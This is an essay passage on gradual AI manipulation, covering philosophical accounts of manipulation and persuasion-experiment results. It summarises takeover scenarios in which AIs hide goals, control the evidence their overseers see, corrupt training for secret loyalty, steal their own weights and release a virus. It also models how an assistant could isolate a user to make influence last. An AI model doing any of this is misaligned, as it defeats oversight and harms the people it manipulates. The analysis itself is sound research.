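Pereboom expects readers to agree that Plum isn't to blame in the first case. He then argues that no difference between successive cases is large enough to make Plum blameworthy, so Plum isn't to blame in the fourth either. He thinks the best explanation for why Plum isn't to blame in any of the four cases is that causes beyond Plum's control determined his decision. If our universe is like Plum's, nobody deserves blame for anything in that sense.

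One reply is that other people intend the result in the early cases but not in the fourth. Pereboom answers that Plum would be just as blameless if a machine that arose by chance did the neuroscientists' work. Michael McKenna runs the series backwards. He begins with the ordinary Plum, whom many people would hold responsible, and argues that if the cases don't differ in any way that matters, the first Plum may be responsible too. A reader moving through Pereboom's series in small steps has some of Gandhi's trouble deciding where to stop, but can still reconsider the first step with the same values as before.

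Gradual manipulation falls somewhere between the second and third cases, since it works over years and by fairly ordinary means, and someone may have planned the result. If Pereboom is right, Ana doesn't deserve blame for neglecting her friends, but neither does anyone who neglects their friends without an assistant's help. His argument therefore can't explain what is special about her case, which may be partly that someone else has wronged her. Plum can complain about what the neuroscientists did to him even if he is blameless, but he has no such complaint in the fourth case, where his actions result from ordinary physical causes and no one has manipulated him.

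John Christman's test deals more directly with whether a desire belongs to the person who has it. In "Autonomy and Personal History" (1991), he proposed that a desire is a person's own if she didn't resist the process that gave it to her, or wouldn't have resisted had she paid attention to that process. In later work he asked whether she would feel alienated from the desire if she learned how she came to have it. Both versions require that she reflect reasonably competently and that whatever shaped the desire didn't also distort her reflection.

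Suppose someone shows Ana how her assistant timed its remarks about the choir and what its maker gained from them. If she is angry and wants her Thursdays back, then by this test her loss of interest in singing wasn't her own. A student who learns that a teacher planned five years of lessons to give her a love of Bach will more likely be grateful, so the test can distinguish manipulation from education. Its result also varies from person to person. One person who learns about the articles on alcohol might thank the assistant for helping her drink less, while another might feel spied on and still be glad to be drinking less.

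A Gandhi with 40% of his reluctance left would probably pass. He remembers every pill and regrets none of them, and the pills weakened his dislike of murder without damaging his reasoning. Christman could accept this result, because a desire can be someone's own and still be terrible. Lars would fail, because he approves of the change to his brain only as a result of that change.

Ana's case is harder to judge. After five years, she trusts the assistant's view of how tired she is more than her own. That may be a distortion or a sensible response to an adviser that has usually been right. If she hears the whole story and accepts it, an observer would have to know how she would have reacted without those five years to tell whether her acceptance counts. The assistant could also tell her the story itself, when she was in a forgiving mood.

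## Researchers' scenarios of AI gaining power through persuasion

Ana's assistant tries to influence one woman, and no rival company, newspaper or government interferes. Researchers who write scenarios have to include such obstacles because they are describing a future they think could happen. But they still decide what happens next, as Asimov did.

The three best-known scenarios in which persuasion helps an AI or its owner take power differ in how much they are meant to predict. The first is meant as an accurate prediction, the second as one plausible story among several, and the third as a prediction only of its ending.

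### "AI 2027": winning over a committee

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025) follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, that is racing a Chinese rival to build superintelligence. Kokotajlo and his colleagues started from the present and repeatedly asked what would happen next, drawing on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. They wrote two endings, one of which is called the "race" ending.

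By October 2027, OpenBrain's safety researchers have found signs that Agent-4, the AI that does much of the company's research, is working against them. That month, someone leaks their memo about this to the *New York Times*. Congress issues subpoenas, foreign leaders demand a pause, and the government sets up a joint committee with OpenBrain to oversee the company. The committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4, which then designs a successor, Agent-5, to serve Agent-4's interests.

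In November, Agent-5 uses the company's emails and internal messages to work out what evidence would make the committee stop it, and makes sure none appears. Evidence that would make the committee trust it arrives quickly and looks excellent. The members already think things are probably fine, and the Chinese company is only a few months behind, so they give Agent-5 more freedom. China's leader offers large concessions in return for a pause, but OpenBrain's leaders persuade the President not to accept.

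In "AI 2027", the most powerful members of Congress, cabinet officials and military leaders can talk to Agent-5 directly by December. Most of them do so for hours every day, and it is the best adviser they have ever had. It slants its advice and trades favors, for example by mentioning that a certain senator might support their plans if they helped with hers. A few people notice that it plays down arguments for anything that would go against its interests, but the evidence is circumstantial. December is probably the last month in which people could have kept control.

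In 2028, officials accept nearly everything Agent-5 recommends. It convinces the American military that China is building terrifying weapons, and the Chinese AIs make the same argument about the United States in Beijing. The following year, the two sides agree to replace their AIs with a joint successor, which secretly serves the AIs' interests rather than either country's. In 2030, when the remaining humans get in the way of its factories, the successor attacks them.

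In the scenario AI 2027, an AI called Agent-5 does its most important persuading over about two months, first with a ten-member committee and then with some senior officials. AI 2027 deliberately doesn't claim that a superintelligence could talk anyone into anything, and says the story would still make sense if Agent-5 were only as good at politics as a typical corporate lobbyist.

That is believable for the committee, which needed little persuading. Its 6–4 vote came before Agent-5 existed. But unlike a typical lobbyist, Agent-5 controls what evidence the committee sees and helps design the system that is supposed to monitor it. Agent-5 could win even if it were a mediocre persuader, but it would probably fail if it were mediocre at AI research, because the company's monitors would be more likely to catch it.

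The authors regard their forecast as much better grounded up to the end of 2026 than after it, and think progress during 2027 could be about five times slower or faster than they describe. All the persuasion occurs in the later, less certain part. One of them wrote a scenario in 2021 that correctly predicted controls on chip exports and training runs costing $100 million. Those predictions are impressive, but they are little evidence that he can predict what senators will believe.

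### Kastner's scenario: an AI that serves its owner

Alex Kastner, a mathematician who works with the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, imagines an AI that helps the head of its company take power. His scenario for the group, *How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world*, uses the same company and roughly the same dates as *AI 2027*.

In August 2027, OpenBrain's chief executive fears that the government will push him aside, so he has an AI secretly corrupt the training of its successors to make them loyal to him. He gets the access he needs by telling a few submissive employees that he is investigating spies. According to Kastner, this already puts him in an essentially winning position, although he has done very little persuading.

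After that, the AI uses persuasion mostly to keep other people out of the chief executive's way. When members of the oversight committee think about grabbing power for themselves, it exaggerates the risks until they give up. It lobbies the government to merge rival AI projects into OpenBrain's. During 2028, it writes the chief executive's speeches and social media posts, and promotes favorable stories about him in people's feeds. It also helps other ambitious people, but not as well, and they have no way to know that he gets better speeches than they do. At important moments, it sabotages his rivals.

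An ally of his wins the presidential election that year, about 15 months after the secret training, and makes him a special adviser. As adviser, he gradually replaces the President's other advisers with people loyal to himself, until the President is a figurehead.

Kastner imagined an AI with superhuman political skill, but he tentatively thinks that the skill of the best human politicians might be enough. The AI would also need to know what everyone involved wants and knows, and to influence them all in a coordinated way. A lawyer who secretly represented both sides of every dispute in town could similarly do very well without being eloquent.

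The advantage would shrink if people took advice from competing systems. The scenario therefore assumes that one company has a large lead, and its chief executive shuts down his American rivals early in 2028. He is also already rich and famous, so he needs much less help than an unknown candidate would.

AI Futures Project staff guess that the chance of a chief executive using AI to become dictator is between 2% and 20%, assuming that AIs don't take over by themselves. Those figures cover every way it could happen. In the LessWrong version of *How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world*, Kastner describes the story as one of a few that seem about equally likely to him, so the chance of this particular story must be lower than the total.

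Kastner also points out that an AI loyal to the chief executive would look the same from outside as one that was using him and would betray him later. The chief executive forms his plan by talking it over with an AI, and he becomes more convinced the more they discuss it. Kastner asks us to assume that the AI is loyal, but if it isn't, the chief executive could be the first person it manipulates.

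### Sable: persuasion as one tool among many

The third story comes from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. According to SuperSummary's study guide to the book, an AI called Sable arranges for its own plans to be reinforced in training. When its maker, Galvanic, rents it out to other companies, the copies start working together. They steal the file containing the trained model and secretly run it on their own computers.

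Galvanic then releases a smaller version to the public. For two months, its copies befriend lonely people, run social media accounts through human helpers, influence lobbyists, and use faked video to earn wages as freelancers. About three months later, Sable starts sabotaging other AI companies, partly by turning researchers against their employers.

Sable does far more by hacking, theft and finally a virus that gives people 12 kinds of cancer than it does by persuasion. Its public version can propose a cure for an individual patient in about an hour, so people give it every suitable chip in the world without needing to be charmed. CelestAI got Lars's consent in a similar way, by making his alternatives worse.

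Sable does not become a superintelligence until about three years after it leaves Galvanic's laboratory, when people have already lost control. The plot would therefore work nearly as well if Sable were no more persuasive than a good con artist, but not if it were bad at hacking or biology.

Scott Alexander, who helped write *AI 2027*, criticizes the story as too dramatic in a review on his blog, Astral Codex Ten. He objects most to an invented technique that makes Sable much smarter when it runs on more chips, because the technique conveniently lets one AI become dangerous before anyone notices. AI in Context's *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* explains how a 40-minute video retold the story without that technique. The plot can therefore work without it, but still depends on the virus.

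| Scenario | Whom the AI persuades | Time taken | What else it depends on | Would the best human persuasion be enough? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "AI 2027" | A committee, then senior officials | About two months | Control of the evidence, useful advice, fear of China | Probably |
| Kastner's scenario | A committee, the government, then the public | About 15 months to the election | Secret loyalty, control of social media, no close rival | Perhaps, if the AI advises nearly everyone |
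| Sable | Lonely people, lobbyists, rival researchers | At least five months before the virus | Hacking, theft, a virus | Almost certainly |

### Whether slightly better persuasion is enough

*Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do*, a LessWrong post, argues that an AI could take over a country without any new kind of persuasion, because people have done it before. The writer was answering a friend who thought there was something like an efficient market for power, in which any easy way of seizing it would already have been used. The friend also thought that people notice strange events and push back.

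The writer replies that Lenin, Hitler and Bonaparte gained power anyway. Lenin failed for years until a war gave him an opportunity, and an AI could also wait for one. It could back many ambitious people at once and put more effort into those who were rising. The writer expects it would start with the heads of AI companies, who tend to believe that AI will turn out well. It could then reach nearly a billion people through the companies' chatbots.

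Dictators have taken over countries, but most people who try fail, so these cases don't show that anyone can do it reliably. An AI could improve its odds by backing many candidates. If it backs 1,000 people who each have an independent 1-in-1,000 chance, there is about a 63% chance that at least one will succeed.

But each candidate might expose the whole scheme. If each has a 1% chance of doing so, the chance that none of the 1,000 does is about 1 in 23,000. The AI could reduce this risk by giving each person good advice and never mentioning the others. It would then depend less on being unusually persuasive than on private knowledge of many people and coordinated contact with all of them, both of which Kastner describes.

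One reader of *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* doubted that AI would soon become much more persuasive than people, because evolution has had a long time to make humans good at persuading each other, but not at mathematics. Another reader imagined a likeable AI that was not especially clever. Five capable people might become attached to it and work together because they all trusted it, even if they would never have trusted one another. This seems easier to achieve than turning a chosen person into a leader like Lenin.

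### Losing influence without a manipulator

In all these stories somebody has a plan, but *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit and colleagues, 2025) describes how people could lose control without one. Economies and governments have served people fairly well partly because companies need workers and customers, and states need taxpayers and soldiers. If AI could fill more of these roles, each company or ministry would have a good reason to use it, and those that refused would fall behind. Governments could then have less and less reason to listen to people, even if people kept their votes.

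Gaining power this way would not require a hostile AI or a single big breakthrough. The Washington Times (2025) quotes OpenAI CEO Sam Altman on a future in which the models "kind of accidentally take over the world." *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classifies this kind of loss of control as unintentional and involving many agents, rather than one agent causing a single defining event.

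When people hand decisions to an AI for convenience, the result could look to them just like gradual manipulation. Suppose a transport ministry starts using an AI to compare bids for new railway lines. Ten years later, ministers approve nearly everything it recommends, and the engineers who could have checked its work have retired. Each decision along the way saved time or money. The AI may have steered the ministry toward this, or everyone may just have done what was convenient.

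The two can also be mixed. Like Ana's assistant, a system trained to hold people's attention might learn to exploit their weaknesses without anyone intending it. A ministry that had come to depend on AI by accident would be an easy target for a later system with a plan.

An investigator could look at who gained from the AI's mistakes at the ministry. If there was no plan, the mistakes should mostly suit the people who sold or bought the system, for example by making a cheap bid look better than it was. It would be more suspicious if the AI kept favoring lines that supplied its own data centers, even though this hurt both the ministry and the seller, and more suspicious still if separate systems in the energy and planning ministries showed the same bias.

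The ministry could also stop using the AI for bids. If people had relied on it only because it was convenient, they would probably complain about the extra work. A manipulative AI would look for another way to get the same lines built, perhaps through the finance minister's assistant. Altered records, or advice that changed when auditors were watching, would also point to a plan.

None of these signs is conclusive. Three ministries that bought the same flawed model would make the same mistakes even if the AI had no plan. A capable manipulator would prefer steps that people could already explain by convenience, and it might pass every test. In Kastner's story, rival companies get to test OpenBrain's AI, and it passes. Their chief executives still don't trust it, but the government attributes their doubts to envy and conspiracy theories.

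### Opposition, luck and long chains of steps

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, thinks gradual scenarios make it too easy for AI to gain power. He criticizes *Gradual Disempowerment* and a similar account for including only feedback that makes things worse. He expects that people would notice what was happening, disagree about what it meant, and organize, which would stop or reverse some trends. He offers historical comparisons as illustrations but doesn't estimate how strong the opposition would be.

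Opposition to AI fades quickly in *AI 2027*. In October, a fifth of Americans name AI as the country's most important problem. By the end of December, politics has become friendlier and hardly anyone listens to the critics. New apps and a booming economy might eventually calm people, but two months seems very short for that.

Rival AIs might also make manipulation harder. AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) starts from a closer race, in which two American competitors are only a month behind OpenBrain. A senator could then ask a second system to check the first one's advice, though the second might not take the senator's side. In *AI 2027*, only the Chinese AI really understands what Agent-5 is doing, and it makes a deal with Agent-5 at people's expense.

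Long plans are also vulnerable to bad luck. In the Sable story, SuperSummary explains, the virus gets out partly because a security monitor is distracted and a researcher mistakes his symptoms for stress. A novelist can arrange such accidents, but an AI would have to cause them, wait for them or manage without them. Being able to try again helps a great deal, as it does for CelestAI. But CelestAI loses almost nothing if it fails to persuade Lars in one conversation, and an AI that tried and failed to release a virus could be shut down.

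Readers may overlook these difficulties because a detailed story tends to feel more likely than a vague one. In a study published in 1983, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked two groups of professional forecasters to estimate the chance of events in the coming year. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations. The other estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and relations would then be broken off. The second group gave higher estimates, although two events together can't be more likely than one of them alone. The invasion supplied a reason for the break, which made the break easier to imagine.

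In *Why did you have Sable's expansion phase go that way?*, on the book's website, Yudkowsky and Soares say they made Sable's rise especially slow and easy to follow. They think a much faster rise was entirely plausible but would have felt less plausible in a story.

Suppose a scenario has ten steps, and each has an 80% chance of happening if the earlier ones have happened. Each step looks likely, but the chance that all ten happen is 0.8 to the tenth power, or about 11%.

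In *Resources for Part II*, Yudkowsky and Soares accept that any particular path becomes very unlikely after only a few choices. But they think the outcome can be easier to predict than the path, because many paths lead to the same outcome. If Sable can't steal money, it can earn some or blackmail someone. If ten independent paths each have an 11% chance of working, the chance that at least one works is about 69%.

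That figure is correct only if the paths are independent, and they rarely are. Nearly all of them require an AI that has goals its makers didn't intend, hides those goals, and avoids being shut down. Suppose the ten paths share their first three steps and differ only in the other seven. The chance that at least one works would be about 46%, and adding more such paths could not raise it above 51%, the chance of getting through the three shared steps. So it is most useful to argue about the steps that every path needs.

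The 80% figure is also invented. An AI that has managed the first five steps is probably more capable than people expected, so the later steps may be likelier than the early ones. If the first five steps have an 80% chance each and the last five have 95%, the single path has a 25% chance rather than 11%. But a writer who has spent months on a story may well assign 80% to a step whose real chance is 50%. Ten steps at 50% each have about a 0.1% chance of all happening.

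Even an 11% chance that humans lose control would be very high. In his review on Astral Codex Ten, Alexander says that people who multiply the probabilities of uncertain steps still find it hard to get the chance of the worst outcome within a decade below 5% or 10%. He doesn't show the calculation, and someone who gave the shared steps low odds could get a much smaller number.

Yudkowsky and Soares compare their prediction to a chess game against the program Stockfish. Nobody can predict its moves, but everyone knows it will win, because chess programs have beaten the best human players for years. But nobody has seen an AI try to take over a government, and a government, unlike a chess player, doesn't have to keep playing by the same rules.

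## Whether small influences add up

A scenario writer can decide that an adviser gains more influence over a senator every week. In real life, part of each week's influence fades before the next week, so the total depends on both how strong the influence is and how fast it fades.

A simple model illustrates this, though nobody has fitted it to real people. Suppose Ana rates her agreement with "I'd be happier without the choir" from 0 to 100. Every week, her assistant's remarks add s points to her rating, and a share d of the accumulated shift fades. The shift levels off at s/d, where the weekly loss equals the weekly gain.

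In this example, s = 1. If nothing fades (d = 0), the shift after a year is 52 points, enough to take Ana from undecided to certain. If a tenth fades every week (d = 0.1), the shift levels off at about 10 points, and another four years of remarks would add almost nothing. If half fades every week (d = 0.5), the shift never gets above 2 points.

In the stories, d is usually close to zero. Gandhi's pills never wear off, and the senators in "AI 2027" never develop doubts during time away at home.

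### How far one conversation moves people

AI systems are now better than expert humans at changing people's minds in a written conversation. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) asked people to rate a British policy position from 0 to 100, discuss it for about 14 minutes with an AI or a human, and rate it again. The human persuaders included ordinary people, professional canvassers and 56 elite debaters. The debaters, four of them world champions, chose the topics, prepared for about eight hours and earned bonuses for doing well. Compared with a chat about something unrelated, the AI systems moved opinions by about 13 points, the debaters by 8.3, the canvassers by 6.9 and ordinary people by 4.7.

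The AI systems won mainly by writing more. Their messages averaged 294 words and arrived within a second, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and it did no better than debaters who had spent eight hours training against it. Across all groups, the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did.

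So 13 points is a poor estimate of s for Ana. Her assistant mentions the choir at the right moment, and an AI that limits itself to a remark or two gives up the advantage that let AI beat the debaters. But Ana trusts her assistant, while the participants were talking to strangers.

The AI was also better at getting people to act. In a separate experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Talking to an AI increased the average gift by about 21 pence, compared with about 7 pence for talking to canvassers who had raised money for that charity. Few people would think hard about giving 21 pence, so this is weak evidence about larger decisions.

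These persuaders argued openly for their positions. Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, gave 233 people an assistant that either tried to help them or secretly tried to steer them toward a harmful choice. The participants considered made-up dilemmas about money or personal conflicts, each with one good option and three bad ones, and rated the options before and after the conversation. In the personal dilemmas, they switched to a harmful option in 42% of cases with the manipulative assistant and 13% with the helpful one. In the financial dilemmas, they switched in about 60% of cases with the manipulative assistant, but the paper's abstract and results disagree on whether the figure for the helpful one was 28% or 36%.

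A second manipulative assistant, which was given a list of established psychological tactics, did about as well as the one given only a hidden aim. Participants also became slightly more likely to switch to harmful choices as they worked through the personal dilemmas, which might be an early sign of influence building up. But this increase could easily be due to chance, and it occurred within a single session. Participants didn't risk losing money or friends, so they may have followed advice that they would have questioned in real life.

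Hiding an aim can also weaken persuasion. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), shopping chatbots promoted sponsored products, and about 61% of participants chose one. A "Sponsored" label and a warning reduced this only to 55.5%, a difference that could be due to chance. When the researchers told the chatbot to conceal that it was selling, the rate fell to 40.7%. A manipulator that must stay hidden for years may therefore have to accept a smaller s.

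In *The AI's Poker Face* (2026), spoken conversations with an AI changed participants' opinions even when it had no instructions to persuade them. But individual reactions vary a lot. In the experiment by Shen and colleagues, participants' ratings changed by about 16 points on average, ignoring direction, yet the median change was close to zero.

### How much of the change lasts

In 2024, OpenAI tested how talking to GPT-4o affected the party preferences of Americans in states with safe Senate races. According to the *GPT-4o System Card* (2024), the effect was only 0.8% a week later.

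Changes in how people feel about others can fade just as quickly. In *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity*, Lira Luttges, Castelo and colleagues (2026) had Democrats chat with either a bot playing a typical Republican or one that discussed cats and dogs. Afterwards, the first group felt 0.46 standard deviations warmer toward Republicans than the second. A week later, the difference was 0.05, too small to distinguish from zero in a study of 1,104 people.

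Changes in political opinion last longer. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, tested 19 AI models on 76,977 British adults. In one experiment, 36% to 42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained after a month.

For the 2026 study, Hackenburg and colleagues went back to participants five to ten months after their conversations about policy, and 2,782 people rated the same positions again. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, about 14% of its original size. The human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. In the charity experiment, neither the AI nor the human persuaders still had a detectable effect on donations. The researchers had not preregistered this follow-up, and the AI's true remaining effect could plausibly be anywhere from 0.4 to 3.3 points. Still, it is impressive that a 14-minute conversation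 had any effect months later.

Changes in moral judgments may last longer, for at least two weeks. In *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality* (2026), some participants talked to an AI that favored judging acts by moral rules, and others to one that favored judging them by their results. Two weeks later, the shift toward rules had partly faded, but the shift toward results had not.

In a smaller study, *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), 53 people in Hong Kong discussed short scenarios with a chatbot, including one in which a manager promotes a relative who does poor work. When the chatbot argued for leniency, the average rating of how immoral the acts were fell from 7.5 to 7.0 on a nine-point scale. It was 6.8 about two weeks later, when 47 people returned. The researchers found no significant change between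 the two later ratings, so although the abstract describes the effect as growing stronger, it is safer to conclude only that it did not noticeably fade.

The best evidence for lasting change comes from Costello, Pennycook and Rand's *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024). People who believed in a conspiracy theory discussed it with an AI that argued against it. Their belief fell by about 20% on average and had not risen again two months later.

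These results differ partly because of what happens after the conversation. Someone who changes her mind about a tax will probably hear the other side on the news within days, but she is unlikely to meet anyone arguing about an imaginary manager. Someone who has learned why a conspiracy theory is wrong also has facts to remember, while the next political argument could undo a warm feeling toward Republicans. If so, d depends on the person's surroundings as well as her memory.

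### What the measured fading implies

Putting these results into the model requires strong assumptions: the same share of the shift fades every week, each contact is as powerful as the first, and the effect of a small remark lasts as long as that of a full conversation. With those assumptions, and s = 1 again, the measured persistence gives very different totals.

| What changed | Time to follow-up | Share left | Implied weekly fading (d) | Shift after a year of weekly contact |
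|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warmth toward the other party | 1 week | 11% | 0.89 | About 1 point |
| Political opinions, 2025 study | 1 month | 36–42% | About 0.2 | About 5 points |
| Political opinions, 2026 study | Usually about 10 months | 14% | About 0.04 | About 20 points |
| Belief in a conspiracy theory | 2 months | Nearly all | Near 0 | Up to 52 points |

The two results for political opinions don't fit the same d. The most likely reason is that the shifts fade quickly at first and slowly afterwards, although the studies also used different AI models and participants. Both results roughly fit a pattern in which a bit more than half of each shift disappears within a few weeks and the rest fades by just under 3% a week. This pattern gives a total of about 13 points after a year.

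In the model, weekly influence on a political opinion could build up to between 5 and 20 times its weekly strength. If the assistant's remarks move Ana by a fifth of a point each week, her opinion shifts by 1 to 4 points over the year, which she would probably never notice and which might not matter. If they move her by 2 points a week, her opinion shifts by 10 to 40 points.

The model fails for stronger persuasion. With s = 13 and d = 0.2, it predicts a shift of 65 points, which is impossible for anyone who starts above 35 on a 100-point scale. Long before Ana's views shifted that far, the assistant would run out of new arguments and she would have less room to move. In the 2026 study, the AI's lead over human persuaders was 8.7 points among people who were initially fairly opposed to a position, but only 3.7 points among those who already leaned toward it. The second group had less room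 to move, which may explain part of the gap. A year of weekly conversations would therefore almost certainly have less effect than the model predicts from the effect of one conversation.

A manipulator can increase the eventual shift by raising s or lowering d. Halving d has the same effect as doubling s, and it may be easier. Ana's assistant could lower d by drafting short replies to her friends from the choir, so that she hears less often from the people who would remind her why she liked singing. None of the persuasion experiments measured the effect of lowering d, because their participants went back to their ordinary lives.

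### Whether tailoring helps

Nearly every fictional manipulator is powerful because it knows its target. Experiments so far have found that using such knowledge makes an argument little more persuasive than a good general one.

In the 2025 study, Hackenburg and colleagues tried three ways of tailoring. They gave the AI a participant's starting opinion and reasons, trained it on conversations labelled with personal details, or used those details to select the reply most likely to persuade. On average, tailoring added 0.43 points, and no method added more than 1 point. Telling the AI to concentrate on facts and evidence added 2.3 points compared with simply telling it to be persuasive.

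Tailoring should work best if the AI can predict how a given person will react. Shen and colleagues asked four AI models to read each conversation and predict the participant's new rating. Giving the models the person's background and personality scores didn't reliably improve their predictions. GPT-4o, the best of the four, was off by about 14 points on average with or without this information.

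Salvi and colleagues' *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (2025) reported that GPT-4 was more persuasive than human debaters when it had personal details about the person it was debating, but not clearly so without them. Matz and colleagues (2024) found that messages tailored to a person's psychological traits could be more persuasive, including in advertising. Neither result comes close to what Rehoboam does in *Westworld* with a complete record of someone's life.

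All of these experiments used thin profiles. A person's age, party and a paragraph of opinions reveal much less than five years of her calendar, messages and late-night questions. The experiments also tested wording rather than timing, and Ana's assistant relies mostly on timing. Richer information might therefore help much more, but no measurement yet shows that it does.

### Nudges and small requests

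Nudges seem well suited to gradual manipulation because a designer can use many of them without anyone objecting. Mertens and colleagues' *The effectiveness of nudging* (2022) combined more than 400 results from over 200 studies and found an average effect of 0.43 standard deviations, which would be substantial for such small changes.

Journals prefer to publish studies that find an effect, so the average effect in published studies is usually too high. Maier and colleagues (2022) reanalyzed the same data in *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*. Their corrected average was 0.04, with a plausible range from zero to 0.14, though they accepted that some nudges might still work.

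Government records avoid much of this problem because they include unpublished trials. In *RCTs to Scale* (2022), Stefano DellaVigna and Elizabeth Linos examined 126 trials by two American nudge units, covering about 23 million people. The nudges raised the share of people who did what the agency wanted by 1.4 percentage points on average, compared with 8.7 points in trials from academic journals. The smaller effect can still be worthwhile for an agency that only has to reword a letter, but a manipulator couldn't count on it to change any particular person's behavior.

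Defaults are often stronger, and their effects can last without further influence. Brigitte Madrian and Dennis Shea found in 2001 that many more employees of an American company joined its pension plan when the company enrolled them automatically. Many of them also kept the contribution rate that the company had chosen. Contributions continued to come out of their pay until they stopped them, so they didn't have to remember an argument or keep believing anything. For choices like this, d can be close to zero even if the person never forms an opinion about it.

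Small requests could also add up by making later requests more likely to succeed. In a 1966 experiment, Jonathan Freedman and Scott Fraser asked Californian homeowners to put a large, ugly road-safety sign in their front yards. Of those who had received no earlier request, 17% agreed, compared with 76% of those who had accepted a small road-safety sign two weeks before. Psychologists call this the foot-in-the-door effect.

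If Ana's assistant could do something similar, s would grow over time. With d = 0.1 and a weekly push that starts at 1 point and gets 2% stronger every week, the shift after a year would be about 23 points instead of 10. But later experiments rarely matched the first one. In 1983, Arthur Beaman and colleagues reviewed 15 years of research and found that the effect was small and that nearly half the studies showed no effect or the opposite one. Even a reliable effect on a second request wouldn't show that people would agree still more readily to the two hundredth.

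### Weeks of contact with the same chatbot

The most direct way to test whether influence accumulates is to expose people to it repeatedly. Several trials have done this for three or four weeks, though mostly to study attachment and loneliness rather than persuasion.

*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports a three-week trial with 1,364 Americans. Those given a chatbot discussed personal problems with it every other day. Some had a flattering chatbot that agreed with them, and others had a neutral or challenging one. By the end, people with the flattering chatbot were nearly as inclined to ask it for advice as to ask close friends and family. The gap between their inclination to ask the chatbot and to ask friends and family was 0.37 points smaller, on a seven-point scale, than in the neutral group.

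That shift appeared early and then stayed about the same. If each week had added an equal amount and nothing had faded, the effect in the third week would have been three times as large as in the first. Even if half of it had faded every week, it would have been 1.75 times as large. So the flattery seems to have changed people's preferences quickly and then kept them there, with little sign that its effect added up.

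People did feel more understood by the chatbot as the weeks went by, especially the flattering one, even though it started every conversation with no memory of the last. Those who used the flattering chatbot also became slightly less satisfied with their real social lives than the neutral group, but they didn't spend less time with other people. Ana's case would also require less time with other people.

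In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), Kirk, Davidson and colleagues had 2,028 British adults talk to an AI every weekday for four weeks. The researchers adjusted the AI's internal workings to make it warmer and more eager for a relationship, or colder and more formal. At first, people found the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth conversation, the difference had shrunk to 4 points.

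Yet participants also became sadder about saying goodbye, by about 2 points a week on average, and more so with the warm versions. Liking something less while wanting it more would be worrying with a drug or a slot machine. But most of the increase came in the final week, when people knew they were about to lose the AI, so the sadness may not have built up steadily. Letting the AI remember earlier conversations made no difference to how much people liked it.

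The two trials found opposite trends in how understood people felt over time. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, that feeling declined by 1.7 points a week. Their trial used a different AI, a different schedule and a broader set of questions, any of which could explain the difference. Because the trend changes direction between two month-long studies, it is a poor basis for predicting what happens in year five.

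Heavy chatbot users often seem worse off, but it's hard to tell why. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. Those who used it longest ended up lonelier and more emotionally dependent on it, even after the researchers adjusted for their earlier scores. But participants chose how long to talk, so people whose month was going badly may have talked more. Average use also stayed at about five minutes a day throughout, though one would expect it to rise if the chatbot were steadily drawing people in.

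*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), a three-week trial with a proper comparison group, found even less. People who talked to a companion chatbot for at least ten minutes a day were no lonelier than people who played word games, and their relationships were no worse. After one and two weeks, the chatbot users had a stronger wish to connect with others.

*Talk2AI* (Carrillo, Taietta and colleagues, 2026) provides the closest match for persuasion itself. In its dataset, 770 Italian adults each had four weekly conversations with the same AI, always on the same topic, such as climate change. After each conversation, they rated how much their opinion had changed. Researchers could use the data to test whether the fourth conversation still changes people's opinions as much as the first. But the study had no comparison group that skipped the conversations, and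 only 770 of the 2,644 people who registered are in the final data. Those who stayed for all four weeks were probably more open to talking with an AI than those who left.

### Passing moods and lasting acts

The evidence so far suggests that changes in attitude fade. A manipulator doesn't always need them to last, though, because a person can act on a new attitude before it fades.

In another experiment by Lira Luttges and colleagues, participants chatted with a bot, then chose between a short conversation with a real supporter of the other party and three minutes of thinking about their own death. Of those whose bot had represented the other party, 67% chose the conversation, compared with 61% of those who had chatted about cats and dogs. If two people became friends through such a conversation, the friendship could easily outlast the warm feeling that led to it.

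The same can happen with a harmful act. Suppose Ana has a 0.1% chance each week of resigning from the choir, and her assistant's remarks raise this to 0.5%. The remarks have no lasting effect on what she thinks, so in the model d = 1. But once she resigns, she doesn't rejoin. Over five years, her chance of leaving rises from about 23% to about 73%.

These numbers are invented, but they show how an influence too small to measure could matter a great deal. In a one-week trial with 1,000 people in each group, about five people would resign on average with the remarks and one without, and that difference could easily be chance. The experiments on persistence would not detect the effect either, because they measure whether opinions have changed, and Ana might feel as fond of singing as ever a week after each remark.

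Small influences add up this way only when the acts they lead to are hard to reverse. If Ana could rejoin the choir as easily as she left, she would probably drift back in during a good week. The assistant must also keep pushing in the same direction for years, while friends, habits and a good concert push the other way. A friend who phoned every Thursday to offer her a lift might cancel out the assistant's remarks.

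### Years, hidden aims and stronger systems

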